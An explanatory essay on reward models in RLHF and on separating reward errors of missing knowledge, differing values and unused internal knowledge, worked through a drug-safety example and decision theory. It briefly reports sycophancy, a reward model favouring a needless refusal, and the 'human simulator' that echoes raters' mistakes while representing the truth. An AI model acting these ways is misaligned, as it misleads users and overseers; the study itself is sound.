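# Whether reward models know more than they use, and how to separate reward errors of knowledge from errors of value

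## What a reward model is and how it can be wrong

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer written by an AI system. Companies that train chatbots use it as a stand-in for human raters, who couldn't read all the answers a chatbot produces during training. The chatbot, usually called the *policy* in this setting, learns to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

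A reward model's scores are sometimes wrong, and the policy learns from wrong scores as readily as from right ones. A score may be wrong because the model lacks a relevant fact, or because it gives something too much or too little weight. The network may also contain the relevant fact in a form that researchers can detect, but produce the same score as if the fact were absent.

### From language model to scorer

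To make a reward model, developers start with a language model that has been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The model's last layer converts its internal state into a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes this replacement in models of the GPT-3 type.

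The new layer, called the head, does very little. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, writes it as

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds everything up. In one of the two reward models Nadaf examined, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Skywork, h has 4,096 entries and the network arrives at it after 32 layers.

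The weights come from preference labels. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the head (usually along with the rest of the network) so that chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Lambert derives the formula above in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. He assumes that each answer has a positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r), where r can be any real number, gives the formula.

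Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, as the predicted probability that the rater chooses A. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training adjusts the weights to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

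A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the level of a score means nothing by itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The average score was about −30 in one model and about +17 in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes the score as a learned signal of preference or utility, which need not track the chance that an answer is correct.

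A single number may not be able to represent human preferences. The usual justification for using one is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. It shows that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, a single utility function represents them, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that essentially none of these consistency conditions hold in practice. Raters' preferences drift while they work, depend on framing and can be circular. Developers fit a single number anyway because it works well enough for training.

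### Judges, and what evaluators are for

Many automatic evaluators have no numerical head. A *judge* is a language model that can still write text and is prompted to evaluate answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. It must also disregard the answers' length, their order and the assistants' names. Other judges rate one answer at a time against a rubric.

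Judges are easier to set up because nobody has to train them. According to Lambert, they tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models, though developers use them widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 79.3 over seven such benchmarks for one of its 8-billion-parameter reward models, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Those two judges date from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to current ones.

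The difference between the two kinds matters for questions about knowledge, because only a judge can answer in words when asked, for example, whether a drug is safe. A reward model with a numerical head outputs only a number, since it no longer has the layer that turned its internal state into words. Nadaf points out that most tools for inspecting language models depend on that layer. Findings about judges may also hold for reward models, but they need to be tested there.

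Evaluators of both kinds do two main jobs. One is in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes an answer, the evaluator scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, which limits how much the policy can change to raise its score. A judge can either give the ratings used as rewards or produce the preference labels used to train a reward model.

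Evaluators are also used for best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it keeps the first. The policy itself doesn't change. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, the method is called rejection sampling, for which Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. A bad score does less lasting damage in best-of-N than in training, because it can only promote an answer the policy could already write, whereas in training it makes similar answers more common.

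### Why a score might leave knowledge out

In this report, a network "knows" a fact, loosely speaking, if its internal state carries information about that fact. What follows does not depend on whether knowledge requires more than this.

A reward model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, on text that includes a good deal of medicine, law and history, but it learns its scoring rule from preference labels, each of which carries very little information. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that even when raters use an eight-point scale, developers commonly reduce their answers to a binary signal before training. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs, by their account the largest curated collection so far, and trained on 26 million of them. At one bit each, those 26 million labels come to a little over 3 megabytes, while the weights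 of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. File size is a crude measure of knowledge, but a gap this wide supports the claim that most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

Labels also leave out the reasons for a choice. Liu and colleagues require annotators to use a search engine when a task involves checking facts, and to have code executed before they call it correct. An annotator might spend ten minutes establishing that a claim is false, but the label used to train the reward model records only that the other answer won. It would be the same if the annotator had merely found that answer more pleasant to read. The label also only ranks the answers against each other. As Lambert observes, the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and sometimes every answer on offer is wrong.

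Training finds a rule that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, and several rules may do this about equally well. If true answers in the data also tend to be longer and more confident, a rule that rewards length and confidence fits most of the labels. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view at the expense of truth) among the known biases of preference data. A network could still represent which claims are true while its reward head responds mostly to these other properties.

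However, if truth helps to predict the labels, training can teach the reward model to use it, because updates can change the whole network and not just the head. Millions of pairs may be enough to do this. The different origins therefore make unused knowledge plausible but don't show that it exists.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the pretrained model affects the reward model built on it. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model ranked one-word replies more alike than their benchmark standing alone would predict. The effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.05 against 0.69 for benchmark standing, and it was measured on a single odd question put to ten models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares two ways of getting a score from the same language model, with the same data and training objective. One uses a linear head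 on the internal state. The other computes the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the answer, and it relied more heavily on superficial cues and often generalised worse. This suggests that the output stage matters too, but doesn't establish it, because training works through the output stage and may have made the two networks differ inside as well.

The head computes the score as a single weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the final state, so the state could move in any of 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) criticises most RLHF pipelines for compressing a rich internal representation into a single value in this way. Compression is not a fault in itself, because a good score should ignore some of what the network represents, which surely includes the language an answer is in. Knowledge counts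 as *unused* only if using it would have improved the score.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

Researchers study what a network represents by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Each layer produces one list of activations for each word fragment of the text, and in the Skywork model above each list has 4,096 entries. The list h that feeds the head is one of these lists. People can seldom interpret an individual entry.

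A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher has a thousand medical answers and knows which contain a false claim. The researcher runs each answer through the evaluator and saves the activations from a middle layer. The researcher then trains the probe on 800 of the answers to predict whether each contains a false claim, and tests it on the other 200. The evaluator's weights don't change. If the probe does well on the test answers, this information is *decodable* from that layer.

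A probe's performance is commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen answer with a false claim than to a randomly chosen answer without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. For example, if two answers with false claims receive 0.9 and 0.6, and two answers without them receive 0.7 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require a cut-off above which an answer counts as false.

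We can run the same test on the evaluator's own score, counting low scores as "false". The Bradley-Terry formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so training leaves the general level of scores free to vary between prompts. Pooling answers to many prompts may therefore make the score look worse than it is. Comparing answers within each prompt avoids this.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses the term *internal-output gap* for the difference in accuracy when a probe beats the evaluator's output. On a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels 45.6 per cent of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6 per cent of the time. The paper distinguishes three claims: that a probe can decode a preference, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used that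 information to reach its verdict. It leaves the third open.

### A drug recommendation that scores too high

A user with a heart condition asks an assistant what to take for back pain. Answer A clearly and confidently recommends a drug that helps most people with back pain but is dangerous for someone with this condition. Answer B advises the user to avoid that drug and talk to a pharmacist. The evaluator scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, so by the formula it predicts that raters would pick A 82% of the time. Anyone who knew the facts and cared about the user would rank B higher.

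If the network has no information about how the drug interacts with the condition, developers need to supply it. They could let the evaluator look up the drug, start from a base model with better medical knowledge, or collect labels from raters who have checked for the interaction. Making the network penalize harm more heavily would not help with this answer, because the network detects no harm in it. The heavier penalty would lower the scores of other answers in which the network does detect a risk, including some where the risk is well worth taking.

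Alternatively, the reward model may recognise the danger and lower the score, but not by enough. Raters who prize a direct answer could easily have taught it to do that. Giving the model the leaflet that comes with the drug would not correct this error. The standard has to change, whether that means changing who the raters are, what their instructions tell them to prioritise, or how much a risk of injury counts against a chance of relief. Somebody also has to decide the right trade-off, which medical data cannot settle.

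In the remaining case, a probe can detect from the activations that the drug is dangerous for this reader, yet the score is as high as it would be for a safe drug. Answer A's confident tone may fully explain the high score. Teaching the model more facts would not help, nor would debating how much harm should count. The repair has to change how the internal state affects the score, for instance by adding the probe's output to the score or by retraining on pairs in which the confident answer is the harmful one. If the diagnosis is right, this would be the easiest of the repairs, because the model already has the knowledge, which is the hardest part to supply.

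Scores alone do not always reveal why an evaluator is wrong. Suppose we test it on many drugs, some safe for the reader and some dangerous. If the evaluator detects the danger but gives it too little weight, the dangerous drugs will score somewhat lower than the safe ones. If the scores do not differ at all, the evaluator may lack the relevant fact or may have it but not use it, and only examining its internals can distinguish the two. An evaluator may also both underestimate the danger and give it too little weight, in which case correcting either problem would remove the part of the error that depends on both.

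## Splitting reward error into missing knowledge, differing values and unused knowledge

To work out how much of a reward error comes from wrong beliefs and how much from differing values, we can write the score as an expected utility. An answer leads to one of several outcomes, s. The evaluator gives each outcome a probability p(s) and a utility u(s), a number for how good or bad the outcome is, and the score is the sum over all outcomes:

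r = Σ p(s)u(s)

The intended score has the same form, but with the correct probabilities p* and the utilities u* of the standard that developers want the evaluator to apply:

r* = Σ p*(s)u*(s)

The formula describes a reward model's score. Nothing in the model's design makes it calculate the score this way, so the network may or may not contain anything like p and u.

### Three terms

The gap between the two scores splits into three terms:

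r − r* = Σ(p − p*)u* + Σp*(u − u*) + Σ(p − p*)(u − u*)

The *epistemic error*, Σ(p − p*)u*, is the error the evaluator would make if its utilities were right but its beliefs were wrong. The *value error*, Σp*(u − u*), is the error it would make with correct beliefs and its own utilities. The *interaction term*, Σ(p − p*)(u − u*), is zero if either the beliefs or the utilities are right. The identity is ordinary algebra and doesn't come from the literature on reward models. Multiplying out the right-hand side leaves Σ(pu − p*u*).

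Suppose the drug that answer A recommends either relieves the user's pain safely or causes serious harm, and for someone with this heart condition the chance of relief is only 0.2. The developers' standard gives relief +10 and harm −10, so the intended score is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The evaluator puts the chance of relief at 0.7 and gives harm only −5, so its score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. That is 11.5 too high. Mixing the two sets of beliefs with the two sets of utilities gives four possible scores:

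| | Intended utilities (+10, −10) | Evaluator's utilities (+10, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chance of relief (0.2) | −6 | −2 |
| Evaluator's chance of relief (0.7) | 4 | 5.5 |

The epistemic error raises the score from −6 to 4, a difference of 10. The value error raises it from −6 to −2, a difference of 4. These add up to 14, but the total error is 11.5, so the interaction term is −2.5. It is negative because the evaluator undercounts a harm that it also considers unlikely. Undercounting the harm by 5 points raises the score by 4 if the chance of harm is 0.8, but by only 1.5 if the evaluator puts that chance at 0.3.

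The level of a reward model's score means nothing by itself, so we set the value of answer B, which advises against the drug, to 0 throughout. The evaluator then scores A 5.5 points above B, when A should be 6 points below.

Errors can also cancel. Another evaluator might put the chance of relief at 0.5 and give harm a value of −20. Its score for answer A would be −5, only 1 point from the intended −6, even though its epistemic error is 6, its value error is −8 and the interaction term is 3. If developers taught it the correct chance and changed nothing else, its score would fall to −14 and its error would grow from 1 point to 8. Correcting an evaluator's facts can therefore make its score worse, and a nearly correct score is weak evidence that its facts are right.

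In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, Emmons describes a measure of the epistemic part alone. This measure, E+, is how far a human evaluator overestimates the total reward of what an AI system did. An evaluator with the developers' utilities and a mistaken 0.7 would overestimate answer A by 10 points. Emmons and his co-workers use E+ to define *deceptive inflation*, and one of their two conditions is that a policy leads to a larger overestimate than the best possible policy does.

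### Why the shares depend on the order of correction

For the same evaluator and the same answer, the share of the 11.5 error attributed to missing knowledge depends on whether developers correct the facts or the utilities first. If they correct the facts first, the score drops from 5.5 to −2, so knowledge accounts for 7.5 (65%) and values for the remaining 4. If they correct the utilities first, the score drops from 5.5 to 4, so values account for only 1.5 and knowledge for 10 (87%).

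One compromise is to average the two orders, which gives 8.75 to knowledge and 2.75 to values, or 76% and 24%. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, gives each side half of the interaction term. The equal split is a convention that nothing about the evaluator requires. A statement such as "three-quarters of this model's error is ignorance" is therefore incomplete without the order of correction or the averaging rule. If the interaction term is zero, all the methods give the same result.

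The four scores in the table don't depend on any such choice and are often more useful than shares. Correcting only the facts would lower answer A's score to −2, below answer B's, while correcting only the utilities would leave it at 4, still above B's. A developer who can make only one repair and mainly wants the right ranking here should correct the facts.

An experiment's design often determines which order it measures. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares a blind judge with an informed judge that receives the same input plus the relevant facts. The judge keeps its own standard throughout, so the comparison corrects facts first. For the drug, it would find an effect of 7.5, whereas someone going by the definition of epistemic error might expect 10.

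The closest published result to the identity concerns planning agents. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) studied agents that learn a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a reward function, which scores each situation. One of his theorems shows that the error in an agent's estimate of how well a course of action will turn out is at most the sum of a reward error and a dynamics error. The proof adds and subtracts a quantity that pairs the true dynamics with the learned reward. In the drug example, that quantity is the −2 in the table, so the proof splits the error into 7.5 and 4, as facts-first correction does, before replacing both parts with upper limits. The proof has no separate interaction term because the dynamics part includes it.

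Talvitie also gives an example in which the best utilities depend on the mistakes in the beliefs. In a simple video game called Shooter, firing a bullet loses 1 point and hitting the middle of a target earns 20. The agent's dynamics model has a small flaw, so after a hit it predicts a garbled picture that never occurs in the real game. Even a perfect reward function could give this picture any value, because it only has to be accurate for pictures that can occur. The agent would plan best if the garbled picture scored 20, since it would then still aim for the middle, but that choice suits only this flaw. In the identity, an outcome that cannot happen has p* = 0, so a wrong utility for it affects only the interaction term and not the value error. For the garbled picture, even u* is undefined. Developers who perfect the values while the beliefs remain wrong can therefore end up with a system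 that plans badly, as Talvitie reports.

### Stevenson on belief and attitude

The distinction between errors of fact and differences in values is older than reward models. In his ethics essays *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in belief, because they cannot both be right. Disagreement in attitude involves desires that cannot both be satisfied, such as when two people want to eat at different restaurants.

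Most arguments about values involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union says that a company ought to pay higher wages and the company says that it ought not. They have opposed attitudes to the pay rise, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has gone up or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Evidence can settle those questions, but whether that would end the dispute depends on the people involved, because attitudes often depend on beliefs but need not. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal once he believes that it will burn him. But Stevenson thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs and still disagree in attitude.

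An attitude in his sense is closer to the whole score r than to the utilities u. The company's attitude to a pay rise already includes its beliefs about living costs, as a score for answer A already includes beliefs about the drug. Value error corresponds to the disagreement that would remain if both sides had the same correct beliefs, which is 4 points in the drug example. This is a reason to prefer the facts-first order when someone has to choose one. That order fits how people usually argue, since they look for facts that might change the other person's mind and treat any remaining disagreement as a real difference in values.

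Stevenson also observed that the argument usually ends when the attitudes agree, even if some beliefs still differ. If the company agrees to the higher wage while still disputing the cost of living, the union has no reason to keep arguing. Developers shouldn't settle for agreement in attitude, because a reward model scores millions of answers, and a wrong belief that did no damage on one may do damage on the next.

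The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example from Stevenson that shows how to tell beliefs and desires apart in principle. A chess expert opens weakly against a novice, perhaps because he believes the move is strong or because he wants to give the novice a chance. He might stop playing the move if his desire to win changed while his beliefs stayed fixed, or if his beliefs changed while his desire stayed fixed. The epistemic and value terms also hold one side fixed while the other varies.

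### Knowledge that does not reach the score

So far, p has stood for the beliefs that the score reflects. The evaluator's activations may contain a better estimate. Suppose researchers find that they encode a 0.3 chance that the drug helps this user, and let q stand for the probabilities in the activations. With the evaluator's own utilities, a score based on q would be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. The 7.5 points that the facts-first order assigns to knowledge then split again:

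Σ(p − p*)u = Σ(p − q)u + Σ(q − p*)u

Disuse accounts for the 6-point drop from 5.5 to −0.5. Ignorance accounts for the 1.5-point drop from −0.5 to −2, because even the internal estimate is a little too optimistic. If we corrected the utilities first, the 10 points for knowledge would split into 8 of disuse and 2 of ignorance. Disuse makes up 80% of the knowledge part in either order, but only because there are two outcomes and so a single probability to get wrong. With three or more outcomes, the proportion can also depend on the utilities. Using the internal estimate would be enough to correct the ranking, since −0.5 puts answer A just below answer B.

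*Unused knowledge* is information that the evaluator represents internally, that would improve its score, and that doesn't affect the score as it should. If the activations encoded a 0.9 chance of relief, that estimate wouldn't count as unused knowledge, because using it would make the score worse. If the score had already moved halfway from 0.7 to 0.3, only the remaining half would count as unused.

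The test of whether a piece of information improves the score should use the intended utilities, because errors can cancel. For the evaluator that gave harm −20, the correct chance of relief made the score worse, but it would be odd to conclude that the correct chance was not knowledge. With the intended utilities, replacing that evaluator's 0.5 with the true 0.2 moves the score from 0 to −6.

A reward model that leaves knowledge out of its score may be doing what it was trained to do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, posed in 2021 by Christiano and colleagues. The problem is how to get a model to report what it represents about the world when people can check only part of it. Christiano and colleagues contrasted a *direct translator*, which reports what the model represents, with a *human simulator*, which reports what a human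 judge would conclude from limited evidence. A reward model learns to predict human choices. If hurried raters tend to put the drug's chance of working at 0.7, a network that represents the chance as 0.3 can still predict their labels best by scoring as if it were 0.7. The 6 points attributed to unused knowledge would then come from correctly predicting the raters' mistake.

Judges that write out their reasons can show something like disuse in plain text. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, with the option of siding with neither. In most cases where a judge took a side despite contrary evidence, its own list included that evidence, although two open-weight judges listed it less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The listed evidence was available to the judge when it reached its verdict, but this doesn't quite show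 disuse, because the judge may have reasonably set the evidence aside as weak. A reward model with a numerical head writes no such list, so researchers have to look for its internal estimate with probes.

Giving the evaluator the relevant fact also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge. Suppose a developer adds a line from the drug's leaflet to the prompt, as in the informed condition of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, and the score falls. The line may have supplied a fact the evaluator lacked, or it may have prompted the evaluator to use a fact it already had.

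We infer p from the score rather than reading it from the network. If we assume utilities of +10 for relief and −5 for serious harm, a score of 5.5 implies a 0.7 chance of relief. An evaluator that made full use of its own estimate, a 0.3 chance of relief, could produce the same score if it valued serious harm at about +3.6, but it would then be counting harm as a benefit. That is hard to believe, so disuse is the better explanation here. If the gap were smaller, an odd weighting of harm might be just as believable as disuse, and we could not tell them apart from a single score.

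### What the split takes for granted

A reward model might not contain separate beliefs and utilities. It might raise the score for a confident tone and lower it for certain alarming words, without representing probabilities or outcomes. Many pairs of p and u would then reproduce its scores equally well. The identity would hold for every pair, but the sizes of the terms would depend on which pair we picked. The split tells us more about the reward model if interventions have the effects it predicts. For instance, if developers retrain the model to give harm twice as much weight, scores should fall most for the answers to which it assigns the highest probability of harm. If scores fall equally for all answers that mention a drug, p and u describe the model poorly.

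The line between fact and value also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we replace relief and harm with a single outcome, "the user takes the drug", which answer A makes certain. The evaluator gives this outcome 5.5 and the standard gives it −6. The probabilities now agree, so the entire 11.5-point difference counts as value error, although the evaluator is as badly informed about the drug as before.

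Learned rewards tend to have this problem because people often like things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of reward learning fail to separate terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which they want as a means to something else. A learned reward may therefore be high before anything good has happened, because people expect something good to follow. A reward model may favour "talk to a pharmacist" for this reason, so what looks like a value partly reflects a belief about what pharmacists do. If such expectations are false, the learned reward function "conflates goals and beliefs", as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) puts it. The learner's own mistakes can have a similar effect. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a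 learner has to estimate what state the world was in when people made their comparisons, and errors in those estimates add a separate term to the reward error, on top of the usual one from limited data. For these reasons, outcomes in the split should be things that people care about for their own sake, such as pain and injury.

Value error is defined only relative to a chosen set of utilities u*, which might come from the average rater, the users, a panel of doctors or a company's written policy. If the developers decided that harm should count as −5, the value error would disappear and the intended score would become −2, with no change to the evaluator. The correct probabilities also depend on what information is assumed. The chance of relief may be 0.2 given the user's condition, but nearly 0 or 1 given a full set of test results.

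The two sets of utilities must also share a scale. An evaluator that gives relief +20 and harm −10, with answer B still at 0, has the same preferences between risky options as one that gives them +10 and −5. But it scores answer A at 11, an error of 17 points. If the facts are corrected first, 15 of those points, or 88%, count as knowledge error, compared with 65% for the evaluator with the smaller utilities. The drug example avoids this problem by fixing answer B at 0 and relief at +10 in both sets, so that only harm can differ. Real evaluators have no such fixed points, so anyone who reports a value error should say how they matched the scales.

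Finally, some words in rating instructions mix fact and value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)*, Stevenson held that ethical words have both a descriptive meaning and an emotive one, which expresses and influences attitudes. People can therefore change an attitude by changing a definition. In the entry's example, soldiers who retreat redefine courage as knowing when to run, so they can call themselves courageous although nothing about the retreat has changed.

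"Harmful" and "honest" work in a similar way. One rater may say that answer A is not harmful because she doesn't know about the heart condition's effect. Another may know the risk precisely and say the same because he thinks adults may choose to take such risks. A label that records only "not harmful" doesn't distinguish between these two raters. Developers can do better by asking separately how likely injury is and how much it should count. With honesty, whether a statement is false is a question of fact, but whether leaving something out makes an answer dishonest depends partly on what people owe one another.

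### Ignorant agents, misaligned agents and uncertainty

Some theoretical work defines the two kinds of error separately. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calls an agent ε-misaligned if its utilities differ from the correct ones by at most ε, and ε-ignorant if its probabilities for what happens next differ from the correct ones by at most ε on any event. The paper derives an upper bound on the loss from each kind of error, for a setting where utilities lie between 0 and 1 at every step and each step counts a fraction γ as much as the one before.

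With γ at 0.9, an agent can achieve a total of at most 10. An error of 0.1 in its utilities can lower that total by at most 2. For an error of 0.1 in its beliefs, the upper limit on the loss is about 9.5. That limit may be up to twice the real worst case, but the loss could still be near 5. Mistaken predictions accumulate over many steps, but a reward model that scores a single answer faces much less of this, so the comparison doesn't show that ignorance is always the worse problem.

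When an agent has both wrong beliefs and wrong utilities, Tětek and colleagues add the limits on the loss from each. They need no interaction term because the limit for wrong beliefs holds for any utilities between 0 and 1, including wrong ones. The sum limits the worst-case loss, but it doesn't explain a particular error or show when two errors cancel. The paper also defines an ε-optimizer, which may choose an action up to ε worse than the best one it could choose given its knowledge. This is the closest counterpart to unused knowledge, although the fault lies in choosing an action rather than in giving a score.

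The paper also uses different terms from those used for reward errors. It describes misaligned agents as having inaccurate knowledge of what humans want, and ignorant agents as having inaccurate knowledge of the environment. One could say that a reward model that undercounts harm lacks a fact about its users. It still makes sense to call this a value error, because fixing it requires information about people's priorities.

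Other reward models divide the score by feature. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) writes the reward as a sum of non-negative factors, each of which may correspond to a recognisable feature, such as politeness or refusal to answer. One factor responded strongly to an assistant that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor helps to locate the error but doesn't explain it, because a model that rewards this refusal may have mistaken the question for one about explosives, or it may have understood the question and value caution far too highly.

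The split into facts and values is easy to confuse with a more common one, between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied this second distinction to reward models in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model replaces the usual head with one that outputs a mean and a spread for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The spread represents variation in human preferences, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models with different random seeds, initial heads and batches of data, and measured how much the three scores differed. Discarding scores with high uncertainty improved the policies they trained.

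Neither kind of uncertainty matches a term in the identity. Suppose half the raters prefer answer A because they don't know about the heart risk, and half prefer answer B because they do. The model would count this variation as aleatoric, although telling the first half about the risk would remove most of it. Disagreement among the three models may reflect missing medical knowledge or too little data on how people weigh relief against harm. Lou and colleagues say that the two uncertainties are usually hard to distinguish. This matters little for their purpose, because a developer can discard an unreliable score without knowing why it is unreliable.

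An evaluator can also be certain and wrong. If every rater undercounts harm in the same way, their labels will agree, and three models trained on those labels will probably agree too. Both measures of uncertainty would then be low, but the value error for the drug would still be 4 points.

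## Why preference labels alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Two raters can give the same preference labels for different reasons. Suppose both compare answer A, which recommends the drug, with a neutral alternative that each of them values at 0. The first rater thinks the drug has a 0.8 chance of bringing relief, and he values relief at +3 and harm at −2. The second puts the chance at only 0.2, but she values relief at +14 and harm at −1. If each scores the answer by its expected utility, the scores are equal:

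0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.0

0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

By the Bradley-Terry formula, each rater picks answer A with probability 0.88. If a developer collected a million labels on this pair from each rater, 88% would favor A in both sets. A reward model trained on either set would learn the same score.

Suppose the developer tells both raters that the chance of relief is 0.2. The first rater's score falls to −1.0, and he picks answer A only 27% of the time. The second rater already believed this, so her score doesn't change. If 0.2 is correct, giving the first rater this information earlier would have fixed his labels, but no fact about the chance of relief will change the second rater's.

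The information separates the two raters because it changes what they believe and leaves their utilities alone. A second question of the same kind is enough to recover all the numbers. Suppose the developer asks both raters to imagine that the chance is 0.5:

| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of the chance of relief | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of relief, value of harm | +3, −2 | +14, −1 |
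| Score for answer A (probability of picking it) | 2.0 (0.88) | 2.0 (0.88) |
| Score if told the chance is 0.2 | −1.0 (0.27) | 2.0 (0.88) |
| Score if told the chance is 0.5 | 0.5 (0.62) | 6.5 (0.998) |

The first rater's score rises by 1.5 when the chance rises by 0.3, so he values relief 5 points above harm. Since he gives a score of −1.0 when the chance is 0.2, he must value harm at −2 and relief at +3. His original score of 2.0 then implies that he believed the chance was 0.8. The same steps recover the second rater's numbers.

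In practice, the developer should compare answer A with something the second rater likes about as much. She picks A 99.8% of the time in the last condition, and at that rate it would take thousands of labels to tell a score of 6.5 from one of 7.5. The raters also have to believe the information they receive. It must not change their values either, which is harder to guarantee, because someone who reads a description of heart failure may start to care more about avoiding harm. The calculation would then count a change in values as a change in belief.

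If the data included ordinary preference labels on an answer about a treatment that everyone knows works, those labels would show how much each rater values relief. This would help separate beliefs from values in the labels on other treatments only if relief is worth the same to a rater whichever treatment brings it.

### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists call this difficulty the problem of *state-dependent utility*. In 1954 Savage showed how to derive both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their choices among acts, where an act gives some outcome in each possible state of the world. He assumed that an outcome has the same value in every state. Health insurance is the usual counterexample, because a sum of money may be worth more or less to a person when they are ill than when they are healthy.

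Without Savage's assumption, choices don't determine the probabilities. A person's choices depend only on the products p(s)u(s). If we replace p with any probabilities q that are above zero in the same states, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s), the products and all the choices stay the same. For the first rater, the products are 2.4 for relief and −0.4 for harm. Someone who thinks the chance of relief is 0.2 and has utilities of +12 and −0.5 has the same products.

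A common way to measure belief is to offer bets. A rater could choose between winning £10 if the drug works and winning £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. Her probability that the drug works is the share of red balls at which she has no preference between the two bets. This assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether or not the drug works. The assumption seems safe for a paid rater judging advice to a stranger, but less safe for a patient judging advice about her own heart.

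Even choices that satisfy all of Savage's conditions can fit more than one combination of beliefs and values. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and an investor is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If we treat a dollar as having constant value, she thinks the two cases are equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If we treat a yen as having constant value, she thinks the first case is twice as likely as the second. Her choices fit both interpretations, so we need something besides her choices to determine which currency has constant value.

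*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) derived probabilities and utilities without requiring preferences in different states to be related. A later note with the same title generalises the main result and sets out the assumptions. The person has ordinary preferences over acts, and also ranks lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome, such as a 30% chance of being ill and receiving £1,000. Both rankings must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and they must agree within each state. The lotteries have stated chances, so the person's own beliefs don't affect how they rank them. The value of each outcome in each state can therefore be inferred from the lottery ranking, and the person's beliefs can then be inferred from their preferences over acts.

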